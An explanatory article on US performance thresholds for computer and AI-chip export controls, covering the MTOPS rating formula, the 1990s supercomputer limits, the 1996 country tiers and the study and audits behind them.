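# Performance Thresholds in Computer Export Controls, from MTOPS to Total Processing Performance

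## What computer export controls restrict, and why they use a number

A performance threshold in computer export controls is a level of computing power above which a company needs the US government's permission to send a computer or chip abroad. The United States has set these thresholds since the early 1990s, at first for supercomputers and since 2022 for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002, writes and administers the rules.

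### Licences, lists and country groups

An export licence is permission for a particular sale. The exporter tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what the goods are, who will receive them and for what use, and BIS approves or refuses the sale after consulting other agencies. According to BIS guidance, most commercial products fall into a residual class, EAR99, which generally needs no licence.

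Goods that may need an export license appear on the Commerce Control List. *Part 738* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations explains the list and sets out its ten categories, including electronics (3) and computers (4). Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are in 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics, A stands for equipment and components (software would have a D), and 090 identifies the entry.

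Whether a listed item needs a licence also depends on its destination. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, which the exporter looks up in a grid called the Country Chart. An X in the cell for that reason and country means that the shipment needs a licence. *Part 738* gives the example of a $10,000 item bound for Chad, which has an X under national security but none under anti-terrorism. One X is enough, so the exporter must apply for a licence or find a licence exception.

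The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* defines a licence exception as permission to export, on stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. The exporter certifies that the export meets those conditions. In the Chad example, the exporter cannot use the exception for small shipments, which the entry caps at $5,000, but another exception may still apply. Computer controls have relied heavily on exceptions. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, that under the 1996 rules the destination determined how powerful a computer an exporter could ship under an exception.

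The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also sorts countries into lettered groups, which it describes in its *Country guidance*. Group A includes the members of the multilateral control regimes, and group B countries qualify for several exceptions and relatively lenient review. Group D covers countries of proliferation concern and those under US arms embargoes, while group E covers supporters of terrorism and countries under a unilateral embargo. Numbers mark the subgroups, and the important one for AI chips is D:5, the arms-embargo list, which includes China. The rule of 19 November 2026, summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also requires one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but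 buyers there with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

An exporter that applies for a licence can judge its chances from the published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses the application unless there is an exceptional reason to approve it, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. In January 2026 BIS moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, and of comparable or weaker chips, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. These exports still needed a licence, but in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS predicted that the change would lead to 100 more applications a year. A threshold can therefore mark the point where the licence requirement begins or the point where a stricter review policy applies.

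### Dual use

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) defines dual-use items as goods with both commercial and military uses. Computers fit this definition unusually well because the same machine can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear test, depending only on the program it runs. McLoughlin and Fergusson list weapons design, battlefield modelling and command systems among the military uses. They also recount a widely repeated anecdote that the designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer far weaker than the processors mass-produced a few years later.

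The military value of a faster computer depends heavily on who buys it, and a speed figure contains no information about the buyer. The designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. Simulating a nuclear explosion requires data and software that come partly from real tests, which few countries have run, so a supercomputer gives limited help to a country without that data. A country that has run tests can use more computing to reduce or replace further tests, and so hide its progress.

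The controls face the same difficulty with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, cites weapons development and cyber-espionage among its reasons for restricting the use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which can run on the same chips and which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

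An export rule can identify a re-entry vehicle by describing it, since hardly anybody buys one for anything but a missile. Missile rules also set figures for range and payload, but they rely mainly on the description. Describing what a computer does can't distinguish a weapons laboratory's machine from a weather service's. Rules can instead restrict computers by buyer and stated purpose, or by a measure of performance. US rules use both, but the first approach depends on the buyer telling the truth.

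A limit on computing performance works if the uses that raise concern need much more computing than ordinary business does. A limit set in the gap between them then blocks dangerous sales but few harmless ones. If there is no gap, any limit either blocks ordinary trade or lets through what it was meant to stop. Much of the argument in the following decades was about whether the gap existed.

According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, defenders of a numerical limit valued having a common measure that everyone could apply to any type of computer. They did not claim it was accurate, but they thought an imperfect measure was better than none. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, rejected this view in 2001, arguing that no single parameter adequately measures a computing system once users can link machines together. It wanted the computer controls eliminated.

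### What the number measures

Export thresholds use peak performance, which is the number of operations per second a machine would complete if all its arithmetic units were always working. Delivered performance is the number it completes when running a real program.

A hypothetical chip has 1,000 arithmetic units, each of which completes two operations per tick of a clock that ticks a billion times a second. Its peak is therefore 2 trillion operations per second. If its memory can supply 125 billion numbers per second, a program that needs a new number from memory for every operation runs at 125 billion operations per second, about 6% of the peak, because the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. A program that uses each number sixteen times could in principle reach the full 2 trillion.

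Peak performance is very useful to a regulator because an exporter can calculate it from the design before selling anything, and different people will get the same answer. Delivered performance, by contrast, depends on which program the computer runs. But the peak figure leaves out any delays that keep the arithmetic units idle. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in 2000 the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, criticized the first measure for ignoring memory retrieval times, the connections between processors and the speed of a computer's internal data paths.

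A performance figure also depends on what counts as an operation. A floating-point operation is a calculation, usually an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, with the digits and the exponent held separately. Physical simulations rely on this format because it can represent both very large and very small quantities. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second.

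Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A 64-bit floating-point number carries about sixteen decimal digits, and a 16-bit one carries about three. Long physical simulations often need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI models can work with much less precision, so developers commonly train and run them with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data movement to and from memory, so a chip can do many more 8-bit operations per second than 64-bit ones. A figure for operations per second therefore means little without the bit length, and a measure based on 64-bit operations can badly underrate a chip designed for AI.

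Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its attached memory. The imaginary chip's 125 billion 64-bit numbers per second come to 1,000 gigabytes per second. The January 2026 policy on chips for China applies to chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts traffic in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, except links to other chips in the same package.

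Interconnect bandwidth matters because of clustering, which means linking many weaker computers or chips to work on one problem. US military researchers were already combining computers in the 1960s, and by the 1990s commercial users commonly did it, at far lower cost than buying one large machine. Clustering is a problem for a threshold that applies to one computer at a time, because ten machines that are each just under the limit have a combined peak of nearly ten times the limit, yet none of them needs a licence.

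A cluster seldom delivers all of that. If the job splits into independent pieces, such as testing a thousand variants of a design, the machines hardly need to communicate and the loss is small. In a weather model, where each patch of air affects its neighbours at every step, the machines keep stopping to exchange results, and a slow interconnect can waste much of their computing power. Still, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, warned in 1999 that clusters of ordinary computers were eroding the controls, even if governments could still control the large stand-alone machines. One proposal was to restrict the network equipment instead. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, critics replied that buyers could get it easily and cheaply from other countries.

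### Why a fixed figure is a forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to about every two years. Chipmakers stayed close to that pace for decades, and the pattern is known as Moore's law.

Anyone who writes a fixed performance threshold into a rule is predicting that computers above it will stay scarce until the next revision. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for computers above 195 millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers reached between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, roughly 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit. If that limit had still applied, it would have covered ordinary office computers.

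A product's controllability, meaning whether a government can keep it from a buyer without undue burden, depends on its size, price and sales channels as well as its scarcity and speed. *High Performance Computers*, the Commerce Department's review of the 1998 controls, observed that computers were becoming easier to obtain or divert as they grew smaller and cheaper and needed less maintenance, while very large ones remained controllable.

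Raising the threshold as commercial computers improve solves the trade problem but not the security problem. The amount of computing needed to design the F-22, for example, did not grow when desktop computers got faster. Each time the government raises the threshold, it stops protecting some uses that once seemed worth protecting, on the ground that it no longer can.

### Agreements with other suppliers

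A national limit also depends on foreign availability, meaning whether a restricted buyer can get an equivalent product from another country. Western governments first dealt with this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which McLoughlin and Fergusson date to 1949. CoCom met in Paris, kept a common list of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and could stop a member's export. It ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict.

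CoCom did not cover sales to non-Communist countries, some of which had weapons programmes. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to third countries. They revised the agreement in 1986, 1990 and 1994.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, is much looser. Its members share lists of arms and dual-use goods and report some of their transfers and refusals, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and may allow a sale that another has refused. Members have also disagreed about the performance threshold. In 1998, according to *High Performance Computers*, 31 members supported removing export controls on all computers below 4,000 MTOPS, and only the United States and the United Kingdom objected.

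Wassenaar's members agreed in December 2005 to change the measure from composite theoretical performance (CTP) to adjusted peak performance (APP), and the United States followed in 2006. The United States introduced total processing performance (TPP) on its own in the October 2023 rule that rewrote the entry for AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) in the Federal Register. APP is still used for whole computers.

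| Measure | Years in US rules | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Composite theoretical performance (CTP) | Early 1990s to 2006 | A computer's theoretical operations of all kinds, in MTOPS |
| Adjusted peak performance (APP) | 2006 onwards | A computer's floating-point additions and multiplications at 64 bits or more, in weighted teraflops |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2023 onwards | A chip's peak operations, weighted by their bit length |

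## The MTOPS measure and the first supercomputer limits

The first US definitions of a supercomputer counted only floating-point arithmetic. A 1988 trade act set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second (MFLOPS). In 1990, the Commerce Department replaced it with three thresholds, at 100, 150 and 300 MFLOPS, for countries with different levels of proliferation risk (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). These definitions left out integer arithmetic and logic operations, which matter a great deal in codebreaking.

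Composite theoretical performance (CTP) put all of these operations on one scale, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Commerce Department began using CTP in 1991, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a critical review by the General Accounting Office (GAO).

### How the formula worked

The method appeared in a technical note at the end of Category 4 of the control list. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a Federal Register rule, revised the note. The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) contains a later version with the same three steps.

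An exporter first worked out the effective calculating rate, R, of each "computing element", typically one arithmetic unit. For floating-point work, R is 1 divided by the time in microseconds that an addition or a multiplication takes, whichever is faster. For whole numbers, R is 1 divided by three times the addition time, so three whole-number additions count as one operation. Many processors are pipelined, meaning they start a new operation before finishing the last one. If such a processor can finish one operation per clock tick, its rate in millions of operations per second equals its clock speed in megahertz.

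The second step adjusted the rate for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number:

L = 1/3 + WL/96

TP = R × L

TP is the theoretical performance of the element. The length factor, L, is 1 for a 64-bit operation, 2/3 for a 32-bit operation and 1/2 for a 16-bit operation. Because L includes a constant 1/3, halving the length of an operation reduces its score by less than half. A processor that does twice as many operations per second at 32 bits as at 64 bits therefore scores a third higher at 32 bits. The exporter had to report the highest score at any supported length.

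A hypothetical workstation processor of the early 1990s has a 150 megahertz clock and completes one 64-bit floating-point addition or multiplication per tick. Its R is 150 and its L is 1, so its TP is 150 MTOPS. If it can instead add two 64-bit whole numbers in a tick, that operation scores only 50, and the exporter ignores the lower score. Because the processor has a single computing element, its CTP equals its TP of 150 MTOPS.

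If the designers change the chip so that it can do an addition and a multiplication in the same clock cycle, it counts as two computing elements under the technical note, and its rating rises to 262.5 MTOPS. In 1993, when the limit was 195 MTOPS, that change would have made an ordinary workstation a supercomputer for export purposes.

The 262.5 comes from the third step, which combined several elements at a discount:

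CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The fastest element counts in full, and each later one is multiplied by a coefficient, C, which depends on whether the elements share memory.

| Element, fastest first | Sharing memory | Separate memories joined by data channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 | 0.75 × k |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.75 | 0.60 × k |
| 65th to 256th | 0.75 | 0.45 × k |
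| 257th onwards | 0.75 | 0.30 × k |

The factor k stands for the speed of the connection. It is the total data rate of an element's channels divided by 20 megabytes per second, and it can't exceed 1.

A machine with eight of the original 150-MTOPS processors sharing one memory would rate 150 × (1 + 7 × 0.75), or 937.5 MTOPS, while simply adding their ratings would give 1,200. A machine with thirteen would rate exactly 1,500 MTOPS.

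The formula reduced the ratings of machines with separate memories more heavily. A machine might have 128 processors of 40 MTOPS each, with 20 megabytes per second of channel capacity per processor, so that k is 1. The first processor counts as 1, the next 31 add 23.25, the next 32 add 19.2 and the last 64 add 28.8. The total is 72.25, and multiplying by 40 gives 2,890 MTOPS, a little over half of the plain sum of 5,120. If the channels ran at half that speed, k would fall to 0.5 and the rating to 1,465 MTOPS. A designer could therefore have moved this machine across the 1,500 MTOPS limit by changing only the channel speed.

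The notes ruled out some obvious ways to understate a computer's performance. An exporter had to use the shortest execution time that the manufacturer certified, and the combination of elements that gave the largest total. If the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure that the processors worked simultaneously, the exporter had to assume that they did.

The rules also made a concession for small machines whose processors took turns using a single path to memory. If no processor exceeded 30 MTOPS and the ordinary calculation gave no more than 194, the exporter could divide the 0.75 factor by the number of processors. Four 20-MTOPS processors would then rate 31.25 MTOPS instead of 65. Because the supercomputer limit was 195 MTOPS, the concession could never take a machine out of the supercomputer class. The concession was still in the 2001 edition, long after that limit had gone.

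### From 195 to 1,500

On 7 June 1991 the White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1991), announced that the United States and Japan had finished talks the day before on exports of supercomputers, meaning computers above 195 MTOPS. For countries of proliferation concern, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two governments would require strict safeguards against misuse and consult each other before each sale. Most American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan, and the agreement was meant to simplify exports to many friendly countries. Fitzwater left the details to a later notice by the Commerce Department, which may be why McLoughlin and Fergusson date the licence requirement to 1992.

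The limit of 195 MTOPS was high for 1991. According to Johnston, CoCom's members judged at a May 1991 meeting that the best computers available outside their group reached 26 MTOPS. But by 1993 ordinary American workstations, which were desk-side machines for engineers, were reaching the supercomputer limit. Their makers sold far more of them than Cray sold supercomputers.

A second, much lower limit caused more trouble. Computers below the supercomputer line still needed an export licence for many destinations if they exceeded 12.5 MTOPS. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) compared that level to a 33 megahertz Intel 486, a chip found in home computers costing about $1,000. The comparison is plausible under the formula. A 33 megahertz chip that adds one pair of 32-bit whole numbers per tick has an R of 11 and a TP of about 7.3 MTOPS.

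Computer companies lobbied hard against both limits. An alliance of 13 of them, including IBM, Apple and Cray Research, sent chief executives to Washington for six weeks in the summer and autumn of 1993. They argued that they would ship tens of thousands of new machines before the end of the year and that the Commerce Department would be overwhelmed by licence applications. The chairman of Silicon Graphics raised the limits with President Clinton over lunch, and Clinton told his aides to be bolder.

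On 29 September 1993 the administration announced that it would immediately raise the licence-free level from 12.5 to 194 MTOPS, propose a level of 500 MTOPS to CoCom, and redefine a supercomputer as a machine of 2,000 MTOPS or more. According to HPC Select News, the industry had asked for exactly these numbers. The publication valued the exports freed from licensing at $24 billion, with another $6 billion possible if the allies agreed. Earlier that month Stephen Bryen, a prominent advocate of strict controls, had warned Congress that looser rules were a "prescription for proliferation".

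The Bureau of Export Administration raised the definition of a supercomputer directly from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS, effective 24 February 1994, according to the Federal Register. Other accounts differ, partly because several limits moved at once. Johnston writes that the administration raised the definition to 2,000 MTOPS and that lobbying then brought it down to 1,500, but 2,000 was an announced aim that never took effect as the definition. The Risk Report's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers*, published in 1995 by a group that tracks arms proliferation, dates the 1,500 definition to December 1993. The governments may have reached their agreement that month, but this is a guess.

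The Bureau of Export Administration said that it had agreed on the new level with "our partner in the supercomputer regime", Japan, and that the United States was still seeking 2,000. The two countries had pledged to apply the same controls, so the United States could not change the limit alone without breaking the arrangement. This suggests that Japan would not go above 1,500, although the Bureau did not explain Japan's reasons.

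Johnston instead attributes the lower figure to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which lobbied loudly against 2,000. The agency may well have weakened the American position. But Japanese reluctance, unlike the agency's lobbying, explains why the US government was still asking Japan for 2,000 on the day it adopted 1,500.

The same rule changed the thresholds at which exporters needed an individual licence, which are the figures most often confused with the supercomputer limit.

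| What the limit decided | Before 24 February 1994 | From 24 February 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the supercomputer rules applied | 195 MTOPS or more | 1,500 MTOPS or more |
| Individual licence for eligible countries on the nuclear non-proliferation list | 195 MTOPS or more | Above 500 MTOPS |
| Individual licence for other eligible countries | 195 MTOPS or more | Above 1,000 MTOPS |

A buyer in a country suspected of building nuclear weapons needed a licence for a 600-MTOPS machine. For a machine of 1,500 MTOPS or more, the buyer also had to accept a security plan to prevent misuse. Supercomputers remained under foreign-policy controls for every destination except Japan.

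CoCom had meanwhile moved its own level to 260 MTOPS, about half of what the United States had proposed. The Bureau adopted that figure too, which let exporters send computers of up to 260 MTOPS to most of the world, including Russia, without an individual licence. Until the day before, computers rated at 195 MTOPS or more had counted as supercomputers.

The change also applied to computers already abroad. Some foreign buyers had accepted restrictions as a condition of an export licence. The 1994 rule released them from those restrictions if their computer fell below the new licence-free level, though they remained liable for earlier violations.

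In May 1994, after CoCom had dissolved, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (1994) introduced another threshold of 1,500 MTOPS, up to which the Bureau would look favourably on licence applications for China and the former Soviet bloc. The regulations also moved Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia into a more lenient country group, which gave them access to faster computers without any change in the thresholds.

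The supercomputer limit of 195 MTOPS lasted 32 months. The limit of 1,500 MTOPS was nearly eight times higher and lasted less than two years, until the country tiers replaced it in January 1996.

### What the rating missed

By 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO) was reporting that government experts and computer companies agreed MTOPS was no longer a valid measure, mainly because it left out memory, connections and the internal data paths, or bus.

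The first step of the calculation excluded memory speed. Exporters had to time operations between registers, the small stores inside the processor. They could use the time for fetching a number from memory only if the processor had no operations between registers. The formula thus measured how fast a processor worked on numbers it already held. Two workstations with the same 150-MTOPS processor had the same rating, even if one had a memory and bus ten times faster and ran a weather model far more quickly.

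The complaint about connections is only partly right, because the factor k did depend on their speed, up to a cap of 20 megabytes per second. A connection of 200 megabytes per second counted no more than one of 20, and by 2001 the control list treated external connections as sensitive only above 1,250 megabytes per second, more than 60 times the cap. The technical note also waived k for the second to twelfth elements if each exceeded 50 MTOPS. When the Bureau revised the note in 1994, this waiver affected only fast processors. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market chips reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so connection speed had no effect on the rating of machines with a dozen processors or fewer.

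Operations per tick, word length and the number of processors all changed the result, as the examples above show, so GAO went too far in describing the measure as "heavily, if not exclusively" dependent on clock rate. But none of these quantities measures how long a processor spends waiting.

One estimate of how much the omissions mattered comes from December 1997, when government officials, industry representatives and academics met under the auspices of the Defense Department to decide whether MTOPS could still rate computers against each other. They found that the performance of delivered systems could differ from the calculated figure by up to a factor of 2 because designs varied so widely, and they expected larger differences soon. They still considered the measure effective for a single computing element but recommended modest refinements for machines with many elements. They also wanted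 the government to re-examine any measure every two years.

An error of a factor of 2 is large compared with some of the differences that governments argued over. The United States and Japan had disagreed over 1,500 versus 2,000 MTOPS, a difference of one third, although two machines with the same rating could differ by more than that in use. But for a government trying to separate supercomputers from office machines in the early 1990s, an outdated limit was the bigger problem. If performance doubles every two years, a rating that is wrong by a factor of 2 misplaces a computer by about two years, and the 195 MTOPS limit was more than two years out of date when the Bureau replaced it.

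### The case for an imperfect yardstick

McLoughlin and Fergusson report that defenders of MTOPS preferred a flawed common measure to having none. Exporters could calculate the rating before a sale, and it applied to very different designs, from signal processors to Cray's vector machines for science.

The search for a replacement gives the defence some support. A technical committee advising the Commerce Department considered three alternatives, and GAO reported problems with each:

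- Counting processors would have been simpler, and the rule would not have needed changing whenever chips improved. But the industry had no agreed definition of a processor, and committee members thought the count no more accurate than MTOPS.
- Linpack, a standard test that times a computer on a real calculation, would have captured some of the waiting. The result changed with the operating system, however, which the exporter might not know, and company representatives expected designers to find ways around any chosen test.
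- A measure of power consumption used watts per MTOPS, adjusted for the size of the box. It would have kept the disputed figure and added a new distortion, since the same computer in a bigger case would score differently. The committee rejected it.

Company representatives had an interest in discrediting the measure because they wanted fewer controls. But officials from the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments had come to the same view by 2000, and the committee warned that the rules would treat computers of equal performance differently.

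None of the three alternatives addressed the problem that the rating described one machine as it left the factory. GAO gave the example of a computer with four processor slots, only one of them filled. If each processor rated 600 MTOPS and all four shared memory, the machine would ship at 600 and reach 1,950 once the buyer filled the other slots. The 1994 rule denied exporters the main licence-free route if they knew that a buyer would use the goods to reach supercomputer level, but it didn't cover exporters who didn't know.

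Ordinary networks left a wider gap in the controls. Under the technical note, exporters did not add up the ratings of computers joined by a local or wide area network, so linked workstations were each rated separately. This made sense when such networks were slow, but by 1999 builders had assembled clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy.

Some experts suggested rating each computer at its maximum performance with every slot filled. This would have accounted for GAO's four-slot machine, but not for a buyer who ordered a hundred small computers and connected them after delivery.

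## The 1996 country tiers and the study behind them

In February 1995, a year after raising the supercomputer definition to 1,500 MTOPS, the Clinton administration began another review of its computer controls. More talks with Japan were due that year, and the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study to inform the review. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, working through Stanford University, had about three months to produce it. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), they tried to derive a limit from evidence about computers and their military uses, whereas earlier limits had come mostly from bargaining between companies, agencies and governments.

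### The range in which a limit can work

According to the study, computer controls rest on three premises. The first is that some problems that matter to national security need very powerful computers, the second is that some countries of concern have the scientists and armed forces to work on those problems, and the third is that governments can keep the computers away from those countries. The controls have no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and no effect if the third is false.

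To turn this into numbers, Goodman and colleagues looked for a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the rating of the most powerful computer that a restricted country can get anyway, by building it or by buying a Western machine that nobody can track. The upper bound is the requirement of the least demanding military application that still needs more than the lower bound.

Suppose that uncontrollable computers reach 4,000 MTOPS, and that four military applications need 1,000, 3,000, 7,000 and 12,000. No export rule can protect the first two. Any limit between 4,000 and 7,000 protects the other two, and setting it at 7,000 spares exporters some paperwork without weakening that protection. If uncontrollable computers later reach 8,000, export rules can no longer protect the 7,000-MTOPS application, and a useful limit must fall between 8,000 and 12,000. Once they pass 12,000, no limit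 is useful unless someone has invented a more demanding application.

The authors wanted the minimum computing performance that each application needed, which is much less than what engineers like to use. They asked the people who ran the programs for the weakest computer they could manage with, then looked up its rating. The minimum often depended on how soon the result was needed. A machine that breaks a code in a week is useless to someone who needs the message within a day. For a problem of fixed size, the minimum falls as programmers find better methods, while uncontrollable computers get faster, so every existing application can eventually run on a computer that the controls can't restrict.

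A government could also weigh trade against security. If many customers wanted computers just above the lower bound and few military applications needed them, it might reasonably leave those applications uncontrolled. The ideal limit would be above a cluster of commercial sales and below a cluster of military uses, although the study warned that such a gap might not exist.

### What makes a computer uncontrollable

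Goodman and colleagues did not treat controllability as a yes-or-no property. It depends on how much money and effort a government and its exporters will spend on tracking machines, and people disagree about how much is reasonable. The authors named six factors:

- Size: a small computer is easy to move and needs no special cooling or power supply.
- Age: owners replace old machines and resell them, and the maker loses track. One manufacturer reported that half of its systems left their original sites within four years.
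- Scalability: if users can add processors themselves, a small computer can become a large one without the maker knowing.
- Number in the field: companies' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.
- Dealers: when a company sells through resellers, nobody sees the whole route from factory to user.
- Entry price: below about half a million dollars, many university and company departments can buy a machine from their own budgets.

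The Challenge series from Silicon Graphics, a maker of powerful workstations, met most of these conditions. Thousands were in use, many sold through third parties, and the largest version had 36 processors sharing one memory. In 1994, a related model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. Owners could upgrade most machines of this kind by switching them off, adding processor boards and restarting them, so the company could know where a machine was without knowing how many processors it contained.

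The study assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, when its successor is arriving and a second-hand market has formed. Its short-range forecast was therefore fairly safe, because the computers that would set the lower bound for 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995. The two-year figure was still a judgement. Although workstation makers often made 70 to 90% of a model's lifetime sales in that time, the study conceded that some models might become uncontrollable after only one year.

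The study excluded clusters of workstations from the lower bound because a cluster had no overall MTOPS rating and its slow connections ruled out some kinds of work. A single shared-memory machine could do almost anything a cluster of the same nominal power could, but not the reverse.

That choice kept the lower bound low. In August 1995 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, estimated that by 1996 a determined user could cluster machines totalling 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS, spend six months to a year adapting a program to them, and get roughly the performance of one 20,000-MTOPS computer on that program. If correct, this estimate gave reason to doubt even limits well above the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues proposed, at least for some kinds of work.

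### The forecast

Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. In their summary, they gave the 1995 figure as between 4,000 and 5,000. GAO, like many later accounts, gives the forecast for 1997 as 7,000.

The study found two groups of military applications above that line, one starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and the other at about 10,000. The first included developing acoustic sensors, processing radar images and infrared tracking from ships. The second included military weather forecasting, unmanned aircraft and, for countries with test data, simulating nuclear blasts. In 1995 a threshold could therefore be set between about 4,200 and 7,000. By 1997 the lower bound would have risen past 7,000, and only the applications from 10,000 upwards would remain protected.

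Nuclear weapons and codebreaking were the main reasons for controlling supercomputers during the Cold War. The study argued that neither could still justify a limit. A country could design a first-generation nuclear weapon on computers that anyone could buy, and codebreaking ran well on linked workstations. About two thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes in the study could also run adequately on clusters of machines whose export could not be controlled.

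Most of what remained was computing aboard aircraft, ships and vehicles, which had to process sensor data immediately and had no room for racks of workstations. For those uses, a computer's size, weight and power consumption mattered as much as its speed, but MTOPS measures only speed.

The authors set out four possible bands and came closest to favouring 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS. A limit of 7,000 would lose very few applications beyond those already lost at 4,000. They saw little reason to set the limit between 7,000 and 10,000, since that would give up the radar and sensor work, and they thought a limit above 10,000 would cause unnecessary losses. They wanted the government to review the limit every year, whatever the figure.

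The study's evidence for the lower bound was better than its evidence for the upper one. The researchers reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications but had time to interview the users of only a small fraction. For most of the applications, they had only databases of what programmes used or hoped to buy. They called it a conjecture that uncontrollable computers could already handle most security applications, or would by 2000.

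### Four tiers instead of one definition

President Clinton announced the new policy on 6 October 1995. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995), he said controls should concentrate on exports that had significant security uses and were not so widely available that controls were ineffective. These two conditions restate the study's two bounds in political language. The review had come on schedule. In 1993 officials had expected to need one within 18 to 24 months, according to *Export Controls on Computers*, a White House fact sheet issued the same day as the announcement.

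The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), published on 25 January, turned the policy into an interim rule. It created a general licence, G-CTP, which let exporters ship computers without applying for each sale. The terms varied across four tiers of countries.

| Tier | Countries | No individual licence needed | Individual licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
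| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Any computer | None |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Up to 10,000 MTOPS | Above 10,000 MTOPS, with possible safeguards above 20,000 |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East | Up to 2,000 MTOPS for all users, and up to 7,000 for civilian users | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and weapons proliferators, and above 7,000 for everyone |
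| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | Below 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria only | Everything else, under a presumption of denial |

Defense Department officials sorted the countries by six criteria: weapons programmes, membership of non-proliferation agreements, quality of export controls, relations with the United States, United Nations sanctions and licensing history. The government could still block the export of a computer of any power to a weapons programme.

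Two of the new limits closely match the study. The 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 is the top of the band that the authors favoured, and the 10,000 limit for tier 2 is where their second group of military applications began. The 2,000 limit for military buyers in tier 3 is harder to explain, because it is less than half of what the authors considered already uncontrollable. According to GAO, officials could neither explain the figure nor produce any document showing how they had chosen it. It may have been carried over from the 2,000 MTOPS that the administration had sought from Japan in 1993, but that is a guess.

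A low limit can still be useful, even though a determined buyer might find a way around it. If a weapons institute has to apply for a licence, the government learns of the purchase and can look into it. Goodman and colleagues had suggested using a limit of 4,200 to 5,000 this way, but no official seems to have made the same argument to GAO for 2,000.

The split between military and civilian buyers also shifted work from the government to the exporter. A company selling a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a customer in Beijing had to decide whether the customer was civilian, and therefore whether it needed a licence. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell civilian and military buyers apart, particularly in China.

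### GAO's objections and the replies

GAO reviewed the decision in September 1998 for a Senate subcommittee. It mainly objected that Goodman and colleagues had asserted that the computers were uncontrollable without demonstrating it. They had written that the cost of preventing leaks was no longer tolerable but had never estimated that cost. Their thresholds were also vague, since a range from 200 machines to several thousand doesn't help an official decide whether a particular model can no longer be controlled. GAO also asked the agencies whether any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer beyond the permitted level, and the agencies provided no evidence that any had.

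The criticism is right about costs and diversions, but it understates the study's evidence. The study included evidence about prices, sales channels and upgrades for particular machines, which made leakage plausible, but no proof that restricted buyers were exploiting these openings. Commerce replied that licence requirements would not prevent diversion unless the limits were realistic enough to enforce, and pointed to the huge number of computers in use worldwide. GAO agreed in principle that larger numbers made control harder, but it wanted actual data, an estimate of enforcement costs and a comparison with other ways of extending the controls. The administration had prepared none of these.

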